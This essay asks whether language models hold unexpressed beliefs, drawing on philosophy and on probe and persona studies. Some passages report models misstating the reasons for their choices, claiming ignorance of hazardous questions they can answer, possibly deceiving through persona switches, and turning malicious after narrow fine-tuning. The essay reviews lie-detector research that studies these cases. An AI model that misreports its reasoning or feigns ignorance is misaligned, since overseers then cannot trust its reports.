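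The method could find a belief that shows in only some outputs. A model might always answer "1" but accept bets that pay only if there are three i's. A single hidden number would then predict its behaviour badly, and two might do better. Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number for all nine models in all three domains, and the predictions hardly improved. In these domains, they found no sign of a second belief that guides only some kinds of answer.

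### Choices that models misdescribe

Interpretivism allows a model to have a belief it misreports, as long as the belief shows in its other behaviour. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for this kind of mismatch. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most to the choice.

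The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute from its choices on 400 problems. They then multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.4 for adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). Drug A is one level better on efficacy, which adds 1.2 in its favour. Drug B is one level better on safety and two levels better on adherence, which add 1.0 and 0.8 in its favour. The total favours B by 0.6, and safety contributes the most to B's score. If the model chooses B and names adherence as its reason, that reason doesn't match the one inferred from its behaviour.

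On new problems, the weights predicted 80.4 percent of choices, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that weighted every attribute equally. The model's stated reason matched the inferred one 61.0 percent of the time, but this figure exaggerates how badly models report their reasons. Freedman and Toni inferred the reason for the choice they had predicted, so when the prediction was wrong, the inferred reason supported the option that the model had rejected. If models name attributes that favour the option they chose, the match rate when the prediction was right would be about 61.0/80.4, or 76 percent. Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were close. When Freedman and Toni inferred reasons for the choices the models actually made, the mismatch rate was 42 percent in the quarter of cases where those attributes were closest and 11 percent in the quarter where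 they were furthest apart.

Some of the mismatches seem to be real misreports. In three model-and-topic combinations, Freedman and Toni took the 314 cases where the inferred and stated reasons differed and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the stated reason.

Freedman and Toni describe the result as a weak form of "superficial belief" limited to these decisions. The weights look more like preferences than beliefs, though a model that gives safety a large weight might believe that safety matters most to patients. Either way, the evidence for an unreported state comes from the model's choices, and there is no comparable evidence in the letter-counting results.

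### Whether to start from behaviour or activations

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should not start by looking for beliefs inside models. The usual method is to list the features of belief, such as the four standards of Herrmann and Levinstein, and search for an internal state that has them. They object that other states could pass the same tests. For example, a model might merely accept a claim for the purpose at hand, or have different beliefs in different contexts. To tell these apart in people, we change the stakes or the evidence they have and see what they do. Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can draw such fine distinctions with probes.

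They borrow their argument from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Some fish sense their surroundings with electric fields, and researchers had applied signals to the fish's whole body to study how the brain responds. They did not realise that prey produce much more localised signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

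Friedman and Duede propose testing language models by varying their training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and gave them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read more about the issue or debated it, both their stated views and their choices changed. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

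The main opposing argument comes from Herrmann and Levinstein, who wrote in 2024 that a language model's behaviour gives little evidence of what it believes, because the model has no body, makes no long-term plans and may have no preferences. It also lacks the evolutionary and cultural history that helps people to interpret each other. But researchers can read and change every number inside it, and restart it in the same state. Goldstein and Levinstein also write that we have "perfect internal access" to these models. Friedman and Duede reply that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a model wants, and they would presumably say the same about what it believes.

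The claim that behaviour is thin evidence is weaker now than it was in 2024. Smolin and Wilder collected 24,000 answers from each model, many of them to equivalent questions that the model answered with no memory of the others, which would be impossible with a person. Models can also use tools to carry out long tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even a model that only writes text has plenty of room to act, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs.

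Internal access is also less complete than "perfect" suggests. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that researchers can see all the numbers inside a model but often don't know what algorithm the model is carrying out. However, Friedman and Duede's objection applies mainly to probes, because an experimenter who edits an activation and observes the effects across many prompts is studying behaviour too.

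Herrmann and Levinstein give an example where looking inside the model seems necessary. A model interviews job applicants and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations, but it is really using the applicants' race or gender. Behavioural tests can often expose this by changing only an applicant's gender and seeing whether the recommendation changes, much as Freedman and Toni removed attributes from their prompts. But if the model relied on something nobody had thought to vary, searching its internal states might be the only way to find it.

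The same is true of letter counts. If Qwen uses its encoded count somewhere, an experimenter who relies on behaviour has to guess which prompts would show it. Tracing which later components read the count could narrow the search. But if no component reads it, the count would not affect behaviour, and a behavioural interpreter would have no reason to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would not call it one either, because it would fail their standard of use.

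## Knowledge without belief, acceptance and divided belief

None of the main theories clearly supports saying that a model believes "distribution" has three i's when it answers "1" and only its activations encode the 3. But saying only that it lacks the belief doesn't distinguish it from a model with no information about the word. Besides in-between belief and subdoxastic states, philosophers have several other descriptions for people who seem neither to believe something nor simply to lack the belief. Some of these fit the model's wrong answer better than the right one it encodes.

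### Knowing without believing

Most philosophers think that knowledge entails belief. On this view, nobody can know that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603 without believing it. In 1966 Colin Radford described a possible exception. Jean is sure that he knows no English history, but when someone quizzes him he gets many dates right, including the year of Elizabeth's death, while feeling that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory with.

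Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave a similar story to people walking across a university campus. Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth I's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, can't recall the date, and writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. Of 30 people, 87 percent said that Kate knew the date, but only 37 percent of another 30 said that she believed it. The gap may depend partly on the word "believe", because 77 percent said yes when asked whether she *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess".

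Their explanation comes from Ryle, who treated knowing as a capacity to get things right and believing as a tendency. Kate has the capacity to give the right date but may lack the tendency to do so under pressure. In *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) reply that Kate dispositionally believes the date all along, and that survey answers fit this view when the question makes the dispositional sense clear.

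The letter-counting model, unlike Kate, does not give the right answer. Her "1603" is the best sign that the date was still in her memory. If she had written "1588", we might still say that she knew the right date, but only because she had recited it that day. The survey also covered a driver who plans a detour around a closed bridge, then forgets the closure the next day and acts on the wrong information. Of the respondents, 67 percent said that he knew the bridge was closed and 50 percent that he believed it was, but here too the evidence comes from what he did earlier.

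Qwen has no such record with letter counts. It may be able to reach 3 by spelling the word out, but being able to work out an answer is not yet knowing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge requires stored information that is available to guide action, and a count that no later layer uses isn't available. "Knows without believing" is a much better description of what Calderon and colleagues found in their tests, where models recalled some stored facts only after reasoning, much as Kate might have recalled her answer with another five minutes.

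### Alief

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet some cling to the sides. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, calls the state behind this reaction an alief. An alief is a cluster of linked responses that something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets off automatically. It typically includes a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (getting off).

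Gendler argues that alief is neither doubt nor forgetting. She once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then reached into her bag for the wallet to put the cash in, while saying aloud that she didn't have it. Aliefs also respond poorly to evidence. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles and chose which one to label "sodium cyanide", but were still reluctant to eat from that bottle.

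An alief is an automatic response, so the term fits the model's wrong answer better than the encoded 3, even though the encoded 3 conflicts with what the model says. Llama-3.2-3B's "14" is a good example, since it is triggered when spaces separate the apples but not when commas do. This response has no obvious feeling attached, though Gendler allows that some aliefs may lack one.

Even then, alief explains only half of the case. The Skywalk visitor also believes that the glass is safe, and she would state this, bet on it and reason from it. Llama at least states the right total when the commas are there. Qwen does nothing comparable to set against its "1", so calling the "1" an alief would not show that Qwen believes the right count.

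### Accepting an answer for a purpose

A lawyer may treat a client's innocence as a premise throughout a trial while believing, on the evidence, that the client is guilty. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another, and that accepting something is more than supposing or pretending. L. Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as having or adopting a policy of using a proposition as a premise, in some or all contexts. Soter explains in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that people can choose what to accept and can do it for practical or moral reasons. Belief follows the evidence more or less automatically and doesn't normally change from one context to another.

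On Soter's own account, acceptance is a lot like suppression. To accept something you don't believe, you stop your belief from having its usual effects on reasoning and action, and rearrange those processes to fit what you accepted. She calls this gating and thinks people do it with the same mechanisms they use to control their emotions. On this model, the encoded 3 would be the belief, the late layers would be the gate, and "1" would be what the model accepts.

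However, Soter's gate acts on something that is already a belief, so finding a component that blocks the encoded 3 would not show that the 3 was a belief before it was blocked. The lawyer also has a reason to set the belief aside and can stop doing so after the trial, but a plain question about spelling gives Qwen no reason to accept "1".

Acceptance fits better where the prompt gives the model a reason to go along with a false answer, as when DeepSeek-V3.2 let a false launch date for the Model S stand in a literature review. GPT-J's late switch to false labels could be similar. In both cases the model may accept the false answer for the task, which leaves open whether it believes the true one.

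The model might merely accept the encoded answer rather than believe it, and Friedman and Duede warn that current probes can't rule this out. Accepted propositions also influence predictions, appear across subjects and have to cohere to some degree, so a state could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief without being one. A belief should respond to new evidence but not to a change in practical stakes alone, whereas an acceptance can change with the stakes. Training a probe on sentences labelled "true" and "false" doesn't teach it this difference. Friedman and Duede think that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project in itself.

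A single probe reading can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but a series of readings might. Researchers could record the probe's score for "There are three i's in 'distribution'" while the prompt offers a reward for some other answer, and again while it gives evidence for another spelling. A score that changed with the reward would suggest acceptance, and one that changed only with the evidence would suggest belief. But Poulis and colleagues found that prompts can also change which direction in the activations tracks truth, so a change in the score might only mean that the probe had stopped working.

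### Belief that depends on the question

Friedman and Duede have the same worry about fragmented belief. If what a person believes can depend on the task, variation between contexts no longer shows that the person merely accepts a proposition.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack can tell you at once which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say he believes that she lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions. If we say he doesn't believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo instead describe him with an access table, which lists situations in which he has to answer or choose, and the information he can use immediately in each.

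GPT-5 is a little like Jack, since it recalled fewer of its stored facts when questions reversed the direction of the source article.

Another of Elga and Rayo's examples is about spelling. Many people have to think about whether any English word ends in "mt", even though they know how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo say that when these people find the answer, information they already had becomes available for a new purpose, and they don't gain new information.

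This is the most promising description of a model that encodes the spelling of "distribution" and miscounts its i's. Elga and Rayo favour a view on which a state of information is defined by the possibilities it rules out. The word has three i's in every possibility where it has its actual spelling, so on this view a model that has the spelling already has the count, and the only question is what it can use the count for. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would disagree, because they distinguish what a person has stored from what that person could infer.

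But an access table has rows only for situations the model itself faces, and a researcher probing its activations is not one of them. The table also doesn't describe how a mind stores information. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a book buyer who wants quick delivery and doesn't care whether the seller keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it on demand. So if no prompt makes the count available, no row contains a 3, however well a probe can decode the count.

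Rows can also be too narrow. Llama-3.2-3B would have the right total in a row for commas and a wrong one in a row for spaces, but a table with a row for every separator and wording would just list the model's answers. Elga and Rayo want rows narrow enough to capture what the person is disposed to do and broad enough to describe it systematically. If a model's successes follow no pattern that anyone can state, it does not have a fragmented belief in any useful sense.

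### A low credence in the right answer

The right answer may also be one of several candidates, each with some weight. If the final probabilities in the invented three-token example (0.17 for "3" and 0.77 for "1") were credences, the model would think it unlikely that the word has three i's, and nobody would say the model believed that it does. This naturally describes ordinary factual errors, where Rana usually found the right answer close behind the wrong one.

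This description is stranger for a counting error. A model that encodes a word's spelling and has a credence of 0.77 that the word has one i puts most of its confidence in something the spelling rules out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same problem about a chess player who doesn't notice that a move allows an easy checkmate. It is hard to say what situation the player has in mind in which the move is safe. Schwarz thinks the player has the information but fails to access it, though he also calls the idea of separately stored fragments a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) combines fragments with credences by giving a person a different set of credences for each kind of choice. A model could then have a low credence that there are three i's when asked for the number, and a high one when asked whether there are more i's than t's.

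In any case, a token probability is not simply a credence. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why with a biased coin. Suppose that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model that predicts text should give "heads" whatever probability the word has in similar texts, and people may write "heads" more often than coins land that way. A model that has to guess the next toss should always say "heads", because that is right 60 percent of the time, while saying it in only 60 percent of guesses is right

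0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

of the time. The ideal probability of the token "heads" is then 1, although the chance of heads is still 0.6.

Training mixes these aims. Pretraining teaches a model to match its texts, which leave out much that is too obvious to mention. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Later training rewards good replies, and the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best reply, though developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. A low probability for "3" could therefore reflect what people write, if the model is a base model, or a learned tendency to concentrate probability on one answer, if it is a chat model.

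A model's most probable reply can also differ from its most probable answer, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model's possible replies are "1" with probability 0.40, "3" with 0.35 and "three" with 0.25. The most probable reply is "1", but the answer three has a total probability of 0.60. Adding up equivalent replies is easy here but much harder for a reply such as "probably three".

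Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write down its probability instead. That number is about the event rather than the words, but it is also an output from a different prompt, so it could miss an overridden count just as the original answer did. The internal scores that researchers use to measure hidden knowledge don't solve the problem either, since they rank answers without measuring how confident the model is in any of them.

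### Changing the concept

If none of the existing descriptions fits, philosophers can revise the concept of belief. Chalmers proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which are states that can be true or false and can help explain what a system does, but need not be mental. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, even if it believes and wants nothing in the ordinary sense. The proposal also covers map-like representations that don't have the structure of a sentence. Chalmers suspects that arguments over which of several such notions is really *belief* are partly about words.

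Schwitzgebel proposes "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk if anyone remembers. It keeps the behavioural dispositions of belief, along with the inferences that we can explain through them, and gives up conscious experience. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it does the following:

- It consistently says so when asked.
- It often says so when the fact is relevant to something else.
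- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter.
- It keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel thought that models from early 2025 were consistent enough about Paris but not about less familiar facts. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then gave the correct answer, cobalt, in the same reply.

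Neither proposal gives much reason to call the overridden count a belief. The thermostat's representation of 60 degrees turns the heating on, and the encoded 3 would need some comparable effect to qualify. Belief* is stricter, because a model that answers "1" fails its first condition. Chalmers also suggests that a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question seems to have a false belief, but Qwen answers "1" for almost any word, which makes that doubtful here.

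The natural objection is that a new word only postpones the question of whether the state guides action. If a generalized attitude has to guide what the model does, researchers still have to find out whether the encoded count does so. If it doesn't have to, the term applies to anything a probe can decode and adds nothing to "encoded". Chalmers himself expects AI systems to act on their beliefs and desires roughly as Stalnaker's formula describes, because he thinks this is part of what believing and wanting are. The new terms do let people investigate how a state affects a model without first agreeing on whether the model is conscious. But Schwitzgebel predicts that people will drop the asterisk that distinguishes the new terms from the ordinary ones.

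The descriptions make different demands on a model, and different results would count against each of them.

| Description | What it requires | What would count against it in a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge without belief | Stored information that the model can use to get the answer right, without a steady tendency to do so | The model gets the answer right only when the prompt supplies it or the model works it out afresh |
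| Alief | An automatic response to a cue, alongside a contrary belief | The response disappears when the model gets contrary evidence, or nothing else it does fits the contrary belief |
| Acceptance | Using the answer as a premise for some purpose | The answer stays the same when the purpose and the stakes change |
| Fragmented belief | An answer that is available for some kinds of task and not for others | No task makes it available, or its availability follows no pattern |
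| Low credence | Some confidence in the right answer, which evidence can raise | The answer's probability doesn't depend on the evidence or on which answer is right |
| Generalized attitude | A state that can be true or false and helps to explain what the model does | Changing the state makes no difference to what the model does |
| Belief* | Stable answers, and inferences that fit them | The model gives a different answer when asked directly |

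## Whose belief it would be: the model, the conversation or the character

Each of these descriptions needs a believer. "The model" can mean the trained weights, which a company may be running in thousands of conversations at once. It can also mean one of those conversations, or the character the model plays in it, such as a helpful assistant or Charles Darwin. If the encoded answer belongs to one of these and the output to another, there may be no single believer that holds a belief without expressing it.

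### The candidates

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a chatbot's users are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to a particular conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. In the strict sense, a model is a mathematical function defined by its architecture and weights. It doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all of it. A piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because companies often spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on the same machine.

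Chalmers favours an entity he calls a thread, which continues even if a different model takes over partway through the conversation, as long as the new model inherits the conversation's history. Beckmann and Butlin think that such a switch would replace one mind with another, if there are minds here at all. For every token it processes, a model stores vectors that attention can use later. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the new line began, and attention carried it forward until the word appeared. A different model can't use those vectors, so it has to process the transcript again and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the other existing candidates. A virtual instance is one model running in one conversation, regardless of hardware.

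An encoded answer could therefore affect more than the next token. After a model has answered "1", information about the i's in "distribution" may remain in the stored vectors, where a later reply could use it. If a later reply did use it, there would be some reason to attribute the belief to the instance. The letter-counting study could not have detected this, because it examined only one predicted token per prompt.

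The remaining candidates for the believer are characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin count a character as a persona only if it is a stable profile that researchers can identify again in other contexts. They think the believer could be a persona within one conversation or a persona across all of a model's conversations.

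Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects to the thread view because a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs. If the thread is the believer, it has changed its mind for no reason, whereas if the character is the believer, one believer has replaced another.

### How the choice changes the verdict

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should describe chatbots as playing roles. We can say that Hamlet believed Claudius was behind the curtain without ascribing that belief to the actor. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) discusses an example from that work in which someone instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, while the model's weights encode the cars' true values. This closely resembles a suppressed answer. On the role-play view, the character, a dishonest seller, believes that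 the cars are worth less than the asking price, and the model has no belief about them. The encoded values only help to explain how the model can play the part.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts that a bare model encodes knowledge but finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that talk of beliefs becomes more legitimate when a system can consult the outside world. On this view, Qwen's weights may encode the spelling of "distribution", but Qwen has no belief about how many i's the word contains. There is no character to hold the belief either, since nothing in the prompt suggests a speaker who knows the count and hides it.

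Chalmers sets aside whether models have real beliefs by defining a quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat meets this standard. But the encoded 3 still doesn't count as a quasi-belief, because a thread in which the only answer is "1" doesn't behave as if there were three.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) use a similar test for real belief. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, the believer is whatever we can predict well by ascribing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Suppose a model answers "1" to the plain question in one conversation and "3" after spelling the word out in another. The model contradicts itself if it is a single believer, but treating each conversation as a separate believer removes the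 contradiction and leaves no hidden belief in either.

Much of the evidence for unexpressed knowledge depends on combining conversations in this way. This evidence is relevant if the believer is the set of weights the conversations share, but much less so if the believer is the one conversation in which the model failed.

| Believer | What counts as evidence | Verdict when a model encodes 3 and outputs "1" |
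| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained weights | Behaviour and internal states in all conversations | A standing belief is possible if other prompts reliably bring out 3 |
| One conversation | Replies and internal states in that conversation | No belief that there are three, unless the count affects something else there |
| A character | What the character would say, infer and do | A child who can't count believes there is one; a liar may believe there are three |

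Beliefs may also have to be attributed to parts of a conversation rather than to the whole. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* reports that a model's inferred beliefs shift as it reasons, so an instance can end up with different inferred beliefs from the base model it runs on.

A defender of hidden belief might say that the weights believe there are three i's and merely play a character who says "1". Berger and Dung explain why Chalmers would resist this. If a model never drops a character, calling its behaviour role-play adds no predictions beyond those we get by ascribing the character's beliefs to the model. On his view, the model has then realised the character and has its quasi-beliefs. Qwen's letter counts give no sign that the model can spell better than the character it is supposedly playing.

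Looking inside the network could still reveal a difference between the model's beliefs and the character's, though Berger and Dung warn that a model playing a character may need to represent what that character believes, and there is no obvious way to distinguish this from a belief of the model's own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead treats characters as plausible candidates for having minds. It compares them to the characters that two Dungeons & Dragons players sustain by keeping track of each other's thinking.

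### When a model plays Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that adopts a character also comes to represent the character's beliefs as true. They used 15 personas from the past, of which ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 others on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a difference in how the model represents the two sets can't be due to whether they are true.

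They induced the personas in four ways. The smallest intervention was a system prompt, standing instructions that described the character. Another put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt without naming the person. The other two changed the model's weights. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training taught the model a written account of the persona's voice and worldview, then trained it further on descriptions of itself in character.

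For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues looked at emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in a much wider range of situations. They took models trained on harmful medical advice and tested them on 13 other categories of statement, including denials of historical atrocities, instead of on the 15 personas.

With the system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B gave the persona's identity in every reply to questions such as what its name was. After persona fine-tuning, it did so in 98.4 percent of replies. With 32 biographical facts, it did so in only about half, mostly for famous people.

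To read the internal effect, the researchers trained truth probes and set their scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The rise in a statement's score is then

rise = score after training − score before training.

To test the model's behaviour, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own words and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second language model judged whether the model stood by the claim. In a separate test, the model answered a question that depended on the claim, and the judge checked whether the model reasoned as if the claim were true. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

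| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed the model's output much more than the probe's readings. Good acting could explain some of the low rate of defence, but not all of it. The instructions for Darwin ask for modesty and a willingness to admit uncertainty, yet the same models defended 64.9 percent of the true statements that their personas would have accepted. They defended only 0.5 percent of the falsehoods that the personas would have rejected.

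Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may partly track how coherent or likely a statement is. The personas' false beliefs averaged 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement, perhaps because old scientific theories sound plausible. Still, a statement's score helped predict behaviour in the persona models. The rate at which they defended a statement rose from about 7 percent at one standard deviation below the average score to 27 percent at one standard deviation above it.

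For emergent misalignment, the rise of 0.28 covers only two categories of statement, denials of atrocities and praise for people who committed them. The 56 percent covers all 13 categories, including neutral ones in which the probe scores hardly moved. So this model, too, defended some falsehoods whose probe scores hardly rose.

Other work suggests that playing a character can change a model's internal representations. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction that separated true from false claims depended on the persona. How much a role changes these representations may therefore depend on how researchers induce the role.

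### A model that defends what it may not represent as true

The probe score rose less than half as much after Open Character Training as it did under emergent misalignment, but the model defended its claims slightly more often. It defended its persona's false beliefs about as often as the persona-fine-tuned models defended true statements.

On a dispositional theory that doesn't require consciousness, this model is a good candidate for believing in the aether. It states the claim in character, usually defends it and usually reasons from it. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. An interpretivist would probably agree, since ascribing the belief lets us predict all this behaviour.

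Theories that treat beliefs as internal states leave more room for doubt. If the probe detects the state that makes something a belief, the small rise suggests that most of the model's earlier view has survived, and that it only accepts the aether while playing Darwin. But Herrmann and Levinstein also require a model to use such a state. If the state no longer governs what the model asserts, defends and infers, it doesn't function as a belief in that conversation. This requirement, which also counts against the encoded 3, therefore weakens the probe as evidence that the model doesn't believe in the aether.

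One possible explanation of the disagreement is that Darwin believes in the aether and the weights do not, but this would need evidence beyond the disagreement itself. Sturgeon and colleagues evaluated the character-trained models with the persona's system prompt in place. If a model stopped defending the aether as soon as the prompt was removed, this would support treating Darwin as a role. If it continued, Chalmers's test would favour saying that the model had realised the character.

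The size of the internal change is also uncertain. The paper describes 0.124 in one place as the rise and in another as the gap that opened between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At that layer, the original model's probe ranked statements in chat format no better than chance. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the gap was 0.20, compared with −0.03 for persona fine-tuning. So character training changed something inside the model that persona fine-tuning did not, but 0.124 is not a reliable measure of how much.

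### Belief as what a model says when it has no reason to lie

Researchers who build lie detectors need to know what a model believes, because a false answer is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of belief from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four models. Under this definition, a model believes what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie, which lets researchers separate lies from honest mistakes.

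von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use almost the same definition but specify whose belief it is. They mean the default assistant's. They asked each question five times under a plain assistant prompt and discarded it if the assistant's answer was wrong. Three models answered each remaining question twice, once as the plain assistant and once in the role of one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 replies, half of them in character.

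Most existing detectors seemed to work when each reply appeared under the prompt that had produced it. But a detector could succeed there by recognising the prompt, because every lie came with a character's prompt and every honest reply with the assistant's. The researchers therefore placed both replies under the character's prompt. Another test concerned obedience. The user asked for an answer in square brackets, and one reply gave the correct answer in round brackets while the other gave a wrong answer in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the detectors on Llama-3.3-70B.

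| Training data for the probe | Replies under their own prompts | Both under the character's prompt | Obedience test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

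A score of 0.032 means that the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient correct one. A probe that seems to detect truth can therefore be detecting whether the model is following instructions. The new probe's perfect score on this test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues trained it partly on prompts that demand wrong answers. Its score of 0.976 with the characters is more informative, because the probe could still distinguish what the assistant would say from what it wouldn't while the model was speaking as a flat-earther. This fits the finding that prompted role-play is shallow.

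The first row does not necessarily undermine the results of Sturgeon and colleagues, who used a similar probe on the same model. They chose a late layer after checking that the probe worked there in chat format (AUROC 0.92), whereas the stress test chose layers by how well each probe did on its own kind of training data. Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the persona study supplied its statements in the user's turn, so we can't tell whether the model would have produced them. Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results with the statements in the model's turn.

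The new probe may still depend on something other than truth. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and the two other tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, but it scored only 0.171 when both replies were given under the character's prompt. An unidentified cue must have caused the low score.

### The same denial, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues studied lies that more closely resemble suppressed answers. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model says that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. With Llama-3.3-70B, the exact reply "I do not know the answer." was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112, depending on the question.

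The researchers first tried a persona direction, the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. In three of the four models, their version generalised better across several kinds of lie than probes trained on a single dataset. But when the wording was identical, it scored 0.721, within the range that random directions reached (up to 0.733). In this part of the benchmark, it mostly tracked whether a reply sounded like a denial.

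They then built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after every question, so the difference between the two sets could not come from the reply.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
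| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

This is some evidence that Llama and Mistral represent whether they can answer a question even while they deny that they can. The evidence is limited because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so the direction may respond to what those questions are about. It also concerns only whether the model has an answer, not which answer it has.

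These cases also show why the choice of believer matters. Al Zami and colleagues mention a possibility that Marks and colleagues raised, in which a model deceives people by switching to a character that doesn't know the answer, although "no persona is ever lying". The character is sincere, so only the model that supplied it could be lying.

### Answers that the model never asserts

If belief is what a model consistently asserts without pressure, a model can't believe an answer it never asserts. A letter-counting model that always answers "1" would believe that the word has one i, whatever a probe recovers from its activations. The stress test would discard the question.

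Even for a model that sometimes outputs "3", the result depends on the prompt. The invented model answered "1" to the plain question in 96 percent of samples. Five samples would all be "1" about 82 percent of the time (0.96⁵), so a test that requires five matching answers would usually record a belief that there is one i. When the model spelled the word out first, it answered "3" in 80 percent of samples. All five would then be "3" only about 33 percent of the time, so the same test would usually record no belief.

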